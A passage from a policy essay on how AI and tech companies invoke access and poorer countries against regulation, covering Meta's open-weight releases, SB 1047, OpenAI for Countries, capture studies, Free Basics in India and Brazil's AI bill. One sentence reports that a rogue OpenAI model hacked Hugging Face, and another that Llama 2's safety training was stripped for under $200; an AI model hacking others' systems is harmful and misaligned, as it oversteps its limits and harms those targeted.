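| September 2024 | Withheld image-capable Llama models from the EU | Unpredictable European regulation |
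| July 2025 | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice | Legal uncertainty, and demands beyond the AI Act |
| July 2025 | Announced that it would be careful about which models to open | Risks from superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Released Muse Spark as a closed model | Promised open models later in the same family |
| August 2026 | Published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer | Less concentrated power, and competition with China |
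| October 2026 | Published weights for Muse Spark, but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed | Access for everyone, but security and performance in the case of Wonder |

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open source would ensure that "more people around the world have access" to AI's benefits and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged that it served Meta's interests, because Meta didn't want to depend on a rival's closed models as it had depended on Apple's phones, and it lost little revenue by giving its models away since it didn't sell access to them.

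Zuckerberg also argued that openness would be safer. If everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can run them on far more computers than a criminal can, so the defenders should have the advantage. The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because defenders would still have to vaccinate people, however much computing power they had.

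California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued any that didn't comply. Meta objected that the bill would hold a developer responsible for what other people did with a model after downloading it. Since a company can't recall a downloaded model, it would have good reason not to publish one, and the start-ups and researchers who build on free models would lose them.

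Meta's reasoning was sound, but the danger was less immediate than it seemed. By Meta's own figure, Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore have covered none of the models Meta was giving away, and people already using them would not have lost them. Meta's next models might well have crossed the threshold, so it was reasonable for the company to plan ahead.

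Wiener amended the bill to meet part of the objection. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies that the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for the result. Meta still opposed the bill. This counts only slightly against Meta on the concession test, because the bill kept the duty that an open developer had most reason to fear, which was to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes involving its model, including versions that others had cheaply modified.

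Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found clear majorities of Californians in favor, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against.

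Lobbying is an ordinary part of democracy, so Meta's doesn't by itself show that it opposed democratic governance. Meta called SB 53, the milder law that California passed a year later, a positive step. That fits its earlier complaint, because SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers responsible for what others do with their models. But in 2025 Meta also set up political committees with tens of millions of dollars to help elect state politicians who favor light AI regulation. A Kenyan developer who would lose free models under a Californian law has no comparable influence over that law.

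### Licence limits and the European code

Meta at first shared LLaMA only with approved researchers in 2023, but someone leaked the weights a week later, as Seger and colleagues note. From Llama 2 onward, Meta let almost anyone download its models, but its licence banned certain uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected to Meta's use of the term. The user threshold hardly matters to a start-up in Nairobi, since only a few of the largest technology companies have that many users.

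Meta's geographical limit was more serious. From September 2024, its licence for image-capable Llama models gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, above all uncertainty over whether European privacy law allowed it to train AI on its users' posts. The restriction could have been legal caution, a way to put pressure on regulators, or both. Meta withheld the models from a region of about 450 million people while promoting open source as a way to reach everyone. It could do the same to a developing country that passed a law it disliked.

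The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta wouldn't sign. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainties, went beyond the AI Act, and would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it. He did not argue that the code would harm poorer countries.

Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights, signed the code, which is evidence against the idea that the code is incompatible with open models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. Refusing to sign didn't exempt Meta from the AI Act. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless a model carries systemic risk. But under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts companies by their number of users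 doesn't qualify, and Llama's licence had such a restriction.

### From open to closed and partly back

Twelve days after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (Nolan, 2025). Nolan interprets this as a possible retreat, since Zuckerberg had presented openness as the safer path a year earlier. But Zuckerberg had already expressed a similar reservation in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta wouldn't publish a model if its abilities changed so much that publishing it would be irresponsible.

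Meta had by then begun hiring an expensive new team to catch up with its rivals, and the team's first model, Muse Spark, released on April 8, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes it as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said on the day of the release that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

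Zuckerberg kept that promise in stages. On August 10 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that it came with an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with far fewer conditions than Llama's. In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg asks whether superintelligence will stay with "a few institutions" or become a tool that empowers everyone.

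The essay's policy requests were about the United States. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wanted energy supplies and infrastructure built faster and no restrictions on distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) adds that he asked the United States to lower barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. Meta had fallen behind rivals with closed models, and Chinese companies led in open-weight models, so freer distillation and support for open models would both help Meta.

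On October 15 Meta published the weights for Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though evidently not all, use it for free.

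Meta also wrote in the announcement that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but its own best model was closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta had recently launched the more advanced Muse Wonder and intended to keep it proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as the reasons.

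Meta therefore does poorly on the consistency test if it claims that openness is the best way to spread AI's benefits safely. Its practice has followed its commercial position fairly closely. It gave its best models away when it didn't sell access to them, closed its new flagship after spending heavily to catch up, and returned to open weights as Chinese models gained ground and businesses began to worry about the cost of closed ones. The more charitable explanation is that Meta believes in openness up to some level of danger, which would also lead it to publish its second-best model and hold back its best.

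The safety explanation would be more convincing if Meta welcomed an outside check on which models are too dangerous to publish. Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta tested the model under its own safety framework and concluded that it met the thresholds for release. SB 1047 would have let a court examine that kind of judgment, and Meta opposed the bill. Meta has changed its views on how open its models should be, but it has much more consistently wanted to make that decision itself.

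### Developers who depend on open weights

The best argument for open-weight models is that organizations in poor countries can build on them, whatever Meta's motives. Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit in Kenya, used Llama 2 to build UlizaLlama, a model that works in Swahili and helps answer text messages from pregnant women and new mothers. In Uganda, Sunbird AI built models for about 30 local languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither organization could have afforded to train a comparable model from scratch. Commercial developers had little reason to build these models, because few speakers of Acholi or Lusoga can pay for a subscription.

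If these developers instead used a foreign company's closed model, they would have to pay in dollars for each use, keep a working connection, and often send patients' messages abroad. The company could also withdraw the model, or change it without warning, which would undo months of testing in Swahili. An open model keeps working as it did when it was downloaded. This also helps scientists, who can't repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has replaced.

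Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself after a rogue OpenAI model hacked it, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to BNN Bloomberg. A government agency in a poor country could face the same problem during an attack, and would have much less influence over the supplier.

Developers who make this case may accept other safety rules but fear ones that would make the original developer liable for every later use, or require it to be able to switch off every copy or know who is using the model. A developer that releases its model openly can't meet the last two requirements. If lawmakers insisted on them, the largest companies could comply by selling access to closed models, but nonprofits in Nairobi or Kampala might have no model to build on.

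Officials who took AI risks seriously have accepted part of the argument. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Biden administration, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for dangerous capabilities but not to restrict them yet. It judged that the evidence didn't show that these models added enough risk, compared with closed models and existing technology, to justify restrictions.

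The first of three main replies is that the rules proposed so far would not have applied to most of the models in question. UlizaLlama started from a model with 7 billion parameters, far too small for SB 1047 or the EU's rules on systemic risk to cover. Still, small models increasingly learn from large ones, so losing the large open models would eventually hurt the small ones too.

Openness can also harm people in the same countries. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 worth of computing. A fraud gang can do the same and use the model to write convincing messages in Swahili, and its victims may live near the clinic that uses UlizaLlama. A developer who speaks for Kenya on this subject represents its developers more than its fraud victims. That doesn't settle the matter, because banning a model would hurt the clinic too.

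Finally, free access to a model's weights does not make its users independent of large AI companies. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that open models leave the chips, data and money in the hands of a few large companies, which also benefit when outsiders build on their systems. Opening a model lets more people do some of the development, but it seldom gives them a share of the profits or a say in governance. Critics in India had already made a similar complaint about Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service, which let the company choose what poor users could reach online.

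No law in California or the EU required Meta to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026. California's SB 53 was already in force then, and Meta still published the weights in October. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework, which SB 53 imposes, is therefore compatible with open release. Strict liability might not be, so developers in poorer countries have good reason to ask legislators to protect people who publish and adapt models. They have less reason to join a campaign against all rules, especially one led by a company that can stop sharing its models with them.

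### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI uses "democratic" to describe a kind of AI that it sells. In May 2025, it launched OpenAI for Countries as the international arm of Stargate, its program for building data centers. The announcement, OpenAI (2025), defines democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples are people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, limits on governments' use of AI to gain control, and a free market. They do not include a vote on how OpenAI develops its models.

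Partner countries get help building data centers on their own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. In return they invest in expanding Stargate, and therefore in what OpenAI calls "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI also promises them a "growing, global network effect", meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. This makes it hard for competitors to win customers, so the promise doesn't fit well with the free competition in OpenAI's definition.

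Partners have some influence, of the kind a large customer has over a supplier. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), the program offers them local sovereignty over data. OpenAI has since described its services as "shaped in ongoing discussions with our partners", and governments choose the problems in a program on natural disasters. But OpenAI still decides what its models can do and when to release them, and it works with the American government on the program. The 2025 announcement addresses wider public influence only by offering to collaborate on future ways to gather "global democratic input".

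OpenAI has tried some of these approaches. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods for involving the public in decisions about AI, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave. Like Meta's forums, these exercises were advisory.

OpenAI's use of the word "democratic" is harder to take at face value because its first partner country was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would have to choose between "democratic AI and autocratic" AI. Since an autocratic government could buy the democratic kind, the distinction seems to depend mainly on the seller's country. It has some substance, because Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party's political line, and a buyer may reasonably want one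 that doesn't. But OpenAI also aims to lead the market. In a document on security for partner countries, OpenAI wrote that it and the United States could "set the global standard for AI infrastructure".

Few of the early partners were poor. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) counts 11 partner countries in January 2026, with more than 350 million people and a combined GDP of about $15.4 trillion. That is about $44,000 per person, roughly three times the world average. The partners include Argentina, a developing country, but also Australia, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Norway. Jordan and Kazakhstan, also developing countries, were among the first to join a separate program for schools and universities. This mix of partners is unsurprising because OpenAI depends on paying customers, but it makes the program weak evidence that the company is spreading AI to those who lack it.

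The same document describes inequality as a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. OpenAI measured this by how much its models reason for the average subscriber in each country, and found that the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per subscriber as those that lagged. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. As OpenAI acknowledges, however, a subscription costs $20 a month everywhere in its comparison, so subscribers in poorer countries are probably unusually keen users. A year's subscription costs about a sixth of an average Pakistani's annual income. If inequality is measured this way, the obvious remedy is to use more of OpenAI's products, and the measure leaves out whether Pakistan has any say in the rules for them.

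Unlike Meta, OpenAI seldom argues that AI rules serve a rich-country agenda. It offers governments a product and an alliance and doesn't ask them to reject safety rules. The two companies' campaigns still overlap in their effect, because a government that runs its schools and hospitals on ChatGPT has more to lose from a dispute with OpenAI and may be slower to regulate it.

### How often companies appeal to inclusion

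Two academic studies looked more broadly at regulatory capture in AI policy, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

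In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which questions policymakers consider, as a channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9. Most of the experts feared that industry pressure would produce weak rules or none. Fewer feared that large companies would write strict rules to shut out small ones, the concern that dominated public debate. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy. The interviews predate the peak of the fight over SB 1047 and Trump's return to office.

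Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some executives who accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation serves their own interests. Their examples include statements by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But they counted the channels companies use rather than the arguments they make, so the study can't show how often companies appeal to access or to poor countries.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted arguments in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws. Two researchers then read each article and marked the mechanisms and justifications they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and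 the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and arguments justifying them in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common argument, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest ranked third. Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12 articles and complaints about inconsistent rules in 7. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that rules exclude poor countries or deny people access to AI, although the paper briefly mentions claims about access.

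The closest example came from Europe, where Meta argued in 2024 that limits on training its models on Europeans' posts would leave the models unable to understand regional languages and cultures properly. India raised the same worry about neglected languages, but it concluded that companies should do more multilingual testing, while Meta wanted fewer limits on its use of people's posts.

The percentages are only approximate. The two readers of each article initially agreed on the full set of mechanisms in just 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35, so the results depended heavily on how they settled their differences in discussion. Birhane and colleagues also regard corporate influence as an emergency, and they count some ordinary political arguments as justifications for capture. Such arguments were more common in the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection. Red tape,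 for example, came up in 28% of those articles and 11% of the Reuters ones.

The absence of poor countries from the list is weak evidence of how often companies invoke them elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues found their Reuters articles by searching for news about AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, and the last period they covered ended in March 2025. A company that told legislators in Brasília or New Delhi that safety rules would hold their country back would probably not have appeared in the sample.

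## Company campaigns in developing countries over Free Basics and Brazil's AI bill

In India in 2015 and in Brazil since 2023, foreign technology companies fought rules that a developing country was writing for itself. Because rich countries were not imposing these rules, the companies and their allies used the other half of the rich-country-agenda objection, arguing that the rules would shut out the poor or hold back the country's development. India settled its dispute in February 2016, so the companies' forecasts there can now be checked. Brazil's AI bill was still waiting for a vote in the lower house in late August 2026.

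### Facebook's free internet service

Facebook, as Meta was then called, wanted India more than any other market. Gulf News' *Inside story of Facebook's biggest setback*, a reprint of a Guardian investigation by Rahul Bhatia, reports that the company expected India to provide over 30% of the users it hoped to add worldwide by 2020. About 100 million Indians already used Facebook in 2014, but most of the country was offline.

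Facebook responded with Internet.org, a service it renamed Free Basics in September 2015. Phone companies let their customers open a set of websites without paying for the data, a practice known as zero-rating. The phone companies bore the cost, hoping that people who tried a little of the internet would pay for full access. Facebook had tested the idea in the Philippines, where the mobile operator Globe offered free access to Facebook and overtook its larger rival within 15 months.

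The Indian version went live in February 2015 on the network of Reliance, the country's fourth-largest phone company. It offered 36 websites chosen by Facebook, plus Facebook itself, the only social network on the list. Zuckerberg had presented the idea as a way out of poverty. He cited a study by the consultancy Deloitte that Facebook had commissioned and supplied the data for. The study found that connecting everyone in emerging markets to the internet could create more than 100 million jobs.

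Osama Manzar, one of the first Indians to object to Free Basics, had advised Facebook's staff for months without pay. He runs the Digital Empowerment Foundation, which teaches people in poor villages to use the internet. He changed his mind when he saw how little the service offered and who controlled it. Nikhil Pahwa, who edits a news site about Indian telecoms, objected that the service broke net neutrality, the principle that a company selling internet access should treat all websites alike. A job site on the free list, for example, would have an advantage over every job site that wasn't.

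In March 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked for public comment on net neutrality. Pahwa and a group of volunteers built a website that let people write to the regulator, and more than a million did so within two weeks. Four websites left Facebook's service. Zuckerberg then promised to stop choosing the sites himself, and Facebook opened the platform to any developer who met its technical rules.

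### The campaign for "digital equality"

On December 9, 2015, the regulator asked the narrower question of whether phone companies could charge different prices for data depending on the website a customer used. The question didn't mention Facebook, but a ban on such pricing would have ended Free Basics in India. The Next Web reports that the regulator had the service suspended that month.

Facebook showed its Indian users a message warning that Free Basics could be banned within weeks, with a button that sent a ready-made email to the regulator. Billboards and full-page newspaper advertisements showed a farmer called Ganesh, who had used the service to learn techniques that doubled his crop. The Indian newspaper Mint put the advertising bill at more than £30 million.

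In *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, a Times of India article, Zuckerberg (2015) compared the service to public libraries, which don't hold every book but still do a lot of good. He accused critics of spreading false claims "even if that means leaving behind 1 billion people" (quoted in Adweek's *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Op-Ed Defending Free Basics in India*). He ended by asking for Free Basics to stay, to help achieve "digital equality for India".

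The regulator received about 2.4 million comments. According to Manupatra's *TRAI questions Facebook about soliciting Differential Pricing feedback* (2016), about 544,000 came from a Facebook email domain and 1.35 million came through an address for Free Basics supporters that identified senders only by mobile number. Together these made up almost four-fifths of the total. Facebook said that 16 million of its users had sent messages, far more than the regulator counted.

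Nearly all the messages were useless to the regulator because they supported Free Basics without answering the regulator's questions. Its chairman, R.S. Sharma, told The Hindu that the responses were "not helpful at all", though he didn't want to ignore so many people. When Facebook insisted that the messages were appropriate, the regulator rebuked it in a letter for turning a consultation into a popularity contest. Deccan Herald reports that supporters of net neutrality had also sent some 381,000 comments by the end of December, using a template that answered all the questions.

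Facebook's formal submission was much better than its mass mailing. In its counter-comments to the regulator, Facebook (2016) asked for regulation that would review each free service on its merits. It suggested criteria such as whether the phone company owned the free website and whether a developer had paid to be included. So Facebook passes the remedy test, although it chose criteria that Free Basics already met, as Facebook pointed out in the submission.

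### India's ruling of February 2016

On February 8, 2016, the regulator, TRAI, banned phone companies from charging different prices for data based on its content and from making deals that had the same effect. It gave its reasons in the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016).

The regulator accepted that free services could bring people online. But because most Indians had never used the internet, it worried that a phone company that chose the free sites would shape what newcomers knew of the world, which would matter less in a country where most people were already connected. It also doubted that newcomers would soon pay for full access, since people who were offline because they couldn't afford data were unlikely to be able to afford it a month later.

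The regulator rejected Facebook's proposal of case-by-case review because each investigation would take time and money, nobody would know in advance what was legal, and rich companies could fight their cases better than start-ups or charities. This is the opposite of the usual argument that strict rules favor large companies. Compared with a simple ban, which costs little to obey, a flexible standard favors companies that can afford more lawyers.

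Facebook had pointed out that the United States and the European Union both preferred case-by-case review. The regulator replied that the Netherlands and Chile had banned the practice outright, and that India should decide based on its own conditions. Here, an American company was asking a developing country to follow the example of rich countries.

Phone companies that broke the rule faced small penalties of 50,000 rupees (about $735) a day, up to a maximum of 5 million rupees. The rule still allowed companies to help the poor by cutting prices for emergency services, or by giving away a limited amount of data as long as customers could use it on any website.

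Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Facebook's board, blamed the decision on Indian anti-colonialism, which he said had been an economic catastrophe. He apologized the next day. A Facebook executive told Bhatia that nobody at the company would have dared to say that about China.

### Whether free services brought people online

Facebook told the regulator that its connectivity projects had brought more than 15 million people online worldwide, and that over half of Free Basics users were paying for internet access within a month. BuzzFeed News asked several of Facebook's partner phone companies about a similar figure, and none could confirm it. One said the program wasn't for people without the internet. Phone companies used it largely to win customers, sometimes from their rivals.

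The Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a coalition that promotes cheaper access, surveyed 1,000 mobile internet users in each of eight developing countries between December 2015 and February 2016. In A4AI's *The Impacts of Emerging Mobile Data Services in Developing Countries* (2016), 88% of those who had used a zero-rated service had been online before they tried it. If only 12% of Free Basics users were newcomers, Free Basics would have needed about 125 million users to bring 15 million people online. Facebook said in its submission only that Free Basics served "millions". Either the share of newcomers was much higher than in the survey or Facebook's count was too high.

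The survey can't settle the question for India. Only about 4% of its Indian respondents, roughly 40 people, had used a zero-rated service, and 15% of those, about six people, first came online that way. The survey also left out people who were still offline, and the coalition acknowledged that poorer and rural people might use free services more.

The best evidence on Facebook's side comes from Colombia, where a single phone company, Tigo, offered Free Basics. *Access & Excess* (Sayer 2018), an Oxford working paper, compared poor households within range of Tigo's towers with households that only other networks reached. After Free Basics arrived, Tigo coverage was associated with an increase of about 16 percentage points in internet access right beside a tower, and the effect disappeared about 3.4 kilometers away. That would be a large gain for poor families. But the households covered by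 Tigo already had more internet access and had been gaining it slightly faster, so some of the difference may not be due to Free Basics.

People who came online this way got a poor version of the internet. Sen, Ahmad and colleagues, in *Inside the Walled Garden*, put two small websites on Free Basics and measured their speed from Pakistan and South Africa. Paid connections were 4 to 12 times faster, partly because Facebook's servers limited the free service's speed. The two sites drew about 47,000 visitors, many with capable phones, which suggests those visitors weren't the poorest. But about half the requests from Pakistan came from the simple browsers found on basic phones, so the service did reach some of the people Facebook said it was for.

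Phone companies also charged some users of Facebook's free services, an estimated $7.8 million a month by July 2021, adjusted for local prices. Benton Institute's *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet. People Got Charged Anyway* summarizes a 2022 Wall Street Journal report on the internal company papers that revealed this. An employee wrote that the charges breach "our transparency principle". Like the tobacco papers, these papers became public years after the argument over policy.

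India meanwhile connected its poor without Free Basics. In September 2016 Reliance Jio, a separate company from Facebook's partner, launched a new network with months of free data for the whole internet, which the regulator's rule allowed. It had 100 million customers within six months, and over the next few years the price of data fell by more than 90% from its earlier level of 200 to 300 rupees per gigabyte. The ban didn't cause this, and the regulator couldn't have counted on it. Indians with older handsets may have lost something for a year or more, because Jio's network needed a 4G phone. But the prediction that a billion people would be left behind was wrong. In 2020 Facebook paid $5.7 billion for about a tenth of Jio's parent company.

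### Who spoke for people who were offline

The funding test is easy to apply to Free Basics because Facebook campaigned under its own name, unlike the cigarette companies that spoke through the tobacco growers' association. Its £30 million advertising budget is more revealing, because at the retail prices of the time it would have bought at least 100 million people 100 megabytes of unrestricted data each, enough for about four hours of browsing. Facebook paid nothing for the data that Free Basics used, and several of the people it lobbied complained to Bhatia that the company had "no skin in the game".

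Facebook also tried to influence Indian organizations in less visible ways. Days before the deadline, Zuckerberg offered NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's lobby, the power to decide which sites appeared on Free Basics. NASSCOM had supported net neutrality. According to one of its former executives, it then told the regulator that it still did but wanted an exception for short-term promotions such as Free Basics.

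The campaign's ready-made emails were poor evidence of consent because they came from Facebook users, who were already online, asking for a service on behalf of people who weren't. The opposition had a similar problem, since its volunteers were coders, lawyers and policy specialists. Manzar's foundation, which made its own submission to the regulator, had a better claim to know what villagers wanted. When the A4AI survey asked users what limit they would accept in exchange for free data, 82% chose a cap on time or volume with every website open. These users were also online, but they lived in developing countries and were answering for themselves.

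Zuckerberg may well have believed in the service. One critic who had exchanged emails with him and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, concluded in the Indian trade publication afaqs! that the company's intentions were good. An executive who spoke to Bhatia pointed to Zuckerberg's intense belief in the company's mission. But Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India and didn't replace it with free data for the whole internet, which the ruling allowed. Free data would have helped unconnected people more and Facebook less. This counts against Facebook on the concession test, although paying for the data would also have cost far more.

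Free Basics kept growing outside India and was active in 63 countries by July 2017, according to Global Voices' *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017). Nothias (2020) found that in Africa Facebook sought less press coverage and talked more with civil society groups, while activists there were busy fighting censorship and internet shutdowns. Facebook had learned to avoid the kind of public argument it had lost in India.

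### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, covers far more than one kind of pricing. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a short AI bill that critics called too close to big technology companies' interests, according to the regional news site RedeGN. The Senate started over with a text written by a committee of legal scholars.

The new bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and rights. It bans those with excessive risk, such as systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. Companies that make or use high-risk systems, for example to choose job applicants or students, must assess the effects on people and take steps to prevent bias. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation and a human review. Developers must also pay authors, musicians and publishers whose work they use to train AI sold in Brazil. A company could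 face a fine of up to 50 million reais, about $8 million when the Senate voted, for each violation.

Brazil's AI bill would make AI developers pay authors, which the EU's AI Act does not do, though the two are similar enough in structure that a critic could call the bill a European import. Earlier versions of the bill also tried to put into practice the right to protection from automation that Brazil's 1988 constitution gives workers.

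The Senate passed the bill on December 10, 2024, after nearly 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The parties had reached a deal, and senators voted without recording individual votes.

By then the bill had lost several duties. Opposition senators had social networks' recommendation algorithms taken off the high-risk list, and the committee weakened the protections for workers. Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group, regretted this in its *Nota pública sobre votação do PL 2338* (2024) but still supported the bill. It warned that traditional industry and the big technology companies were trying to dilute the bill, above all by removing the chapter on authors' rights. The Senate kept that chapter.

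### Who said the bill would leave Brazil behind

Opponents said the bill would make Brazil less competitive. In Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), published a week before the vote, business groups asked senators to change the rules on authors' rights and listed what AI could do for Brazilian health, education, farming and industry. Brasscom is a trade association for technology companies whose members include Brazilian firms such as Stefanini and Totvs as well as Google, IBM and Microsoft. The note did not make clear whose costs it was mainly about.

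The best-documented opponent of Brazil's AI bill is a Brazilian group, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which represents the country's manufacturers. Brasil de Fato reports that lobbying by the CNI and technology companies, along with resistance from right-wing parties, stopped an earlier attempt to vote on the bill in committee. It also reports that Google and Meta resisted the bill.

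The committee reopened its report to new amendments and hearings. Minutes from the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, show that Senator Marcos Pontes, of the right-wing Liberal Party, asked for a hearing on self-regulation, and that the first speaker listed was a lawyer representing the confederation's president. Other Senate minutes show that 198 amendments were proposed before the committee's final text, and that the rapporteur, the senator in charge of drafting, accepted 27 in full and at least 52 in part. These numbers show that the bill was open to change, but not who wrote the amendments, some of which were proposed by senators who wanted a stricter law.

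Journalists have reported some of what the minutes leave out. Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation*, an investigation by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, describes more than a year of struggle between ministries, companies and civil society groups. It finds that private lobbying led to several revisions. The dispute over platforms' responsibility for accurate information became one about free speech, which gave the companies allies who had little interest in Brazil's competitiveness.

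Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative outlet, led 17 media organizations in a wider study of technology lobbying. It reports that company lobbyists working on an earlier Brazilian bill on social media platforms made hundreds of visits to members of Congress, paid for events, hired former officials including the ex-president Michel Temer, and supported seemingly independent movements with ties to companies. It says the companies later refined these methods for other campaigns against regulation. Similar lobbying on the AI bill is therefore likely, but the visits and movements it documented concerned the earlier bill.

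### Brazilian firms and foreign platforms

The claim that a law will hold Brazil back can come from a Brazilian firm that would have to obey it or from a foreign company that finds the argument useful. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who would pay to comply with each part of the bill.

| Part of the bill | Who would bear most of the cost | What happened in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments and bias checks for high-risk uses | Brazilian employers, schools and hospitals, and their software suppliers, Brazilian and foreign | Stayed |
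| Social networks' recommendation algorithms on the high-risk list | Foreign platforms such as Meta, YouTube and TikTok | Removed |
| Protection of workers from automation | Any employer in Brazil | Weakened |
| Payment to authors for training data | Mostly foreign developers of large models, and a few Brazilian ones | Stayed |

The bill does burden Brazilian firms where it regulates uses of AI. A company in Recife that sells software for screening job applicants would have to document its system and test it for bias, which is hardest for a small firm. The company could ask for simpler forms or more time, which would keep the protection for applicants. The confederation's members also had their own interest in weaker rules on automation, since they employ the workers, and could have made that argument without a foreign company's help.

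No Brazilian company runs a social network on the scale of Instagram or YouTube, so when social media algorithms were taken off the bill's high-risk list, almost all the savings went to foreign companies. Those companies could hardly argue that the rule would make Brazilian industry fall behind, though they could still argue that it threatened free speech, as some senators sincerely believed.

The rule on authors' rights is harder to classify. Most of the companies that train large models are American or Chinese, and the payments would go to Brazilian musicians, writers and newspapers, whose associations lobbied for the rule. But a few Brazilian developers, such as Maritaca AI, train models in Portuguese and need Brazilian texts most. They could have to pay for material that a foreign rival had already collected for free. The Senate's text partly addresses this by making payments depend on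 the developer's size. A trade association worried mainly about Maritaca could have asked for a full exemption for small developers, which would not have benefited Google.

Foreign companies can also cause the harm that critics of AI rules warn about. In July 2024 Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil after the data protection authority stopped it from training AI on Brazilians' posts. The authority later reached an agreement with Meta and lifted its order. Brazilians went without the tools for a while because Meta chose to withdraw them, although the order restricted only training.

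The funding test is harder to apply in Brazil than in India. Brazil had no public register of lobbyists during the Senate debate, so outsiders relied on minutes and journalists. Their findings suggest ordinary lobbying over the AI bill, much of it by organizations that Brazilian industry funds. No published company documents show foreign firms directing the Brazilian groups.

The consent test favors the bill because an elected Senate passed it with the agreement of most parties, after hearings in which its opponents spoke. Brazilian manufacturers can legitimately claim to speak for part of the country, but neither they nor Meta can speak for all of it. The Brazilian unions and artists who wanted a stronger bill have as legitimate a claim as the manufacturers.

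### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

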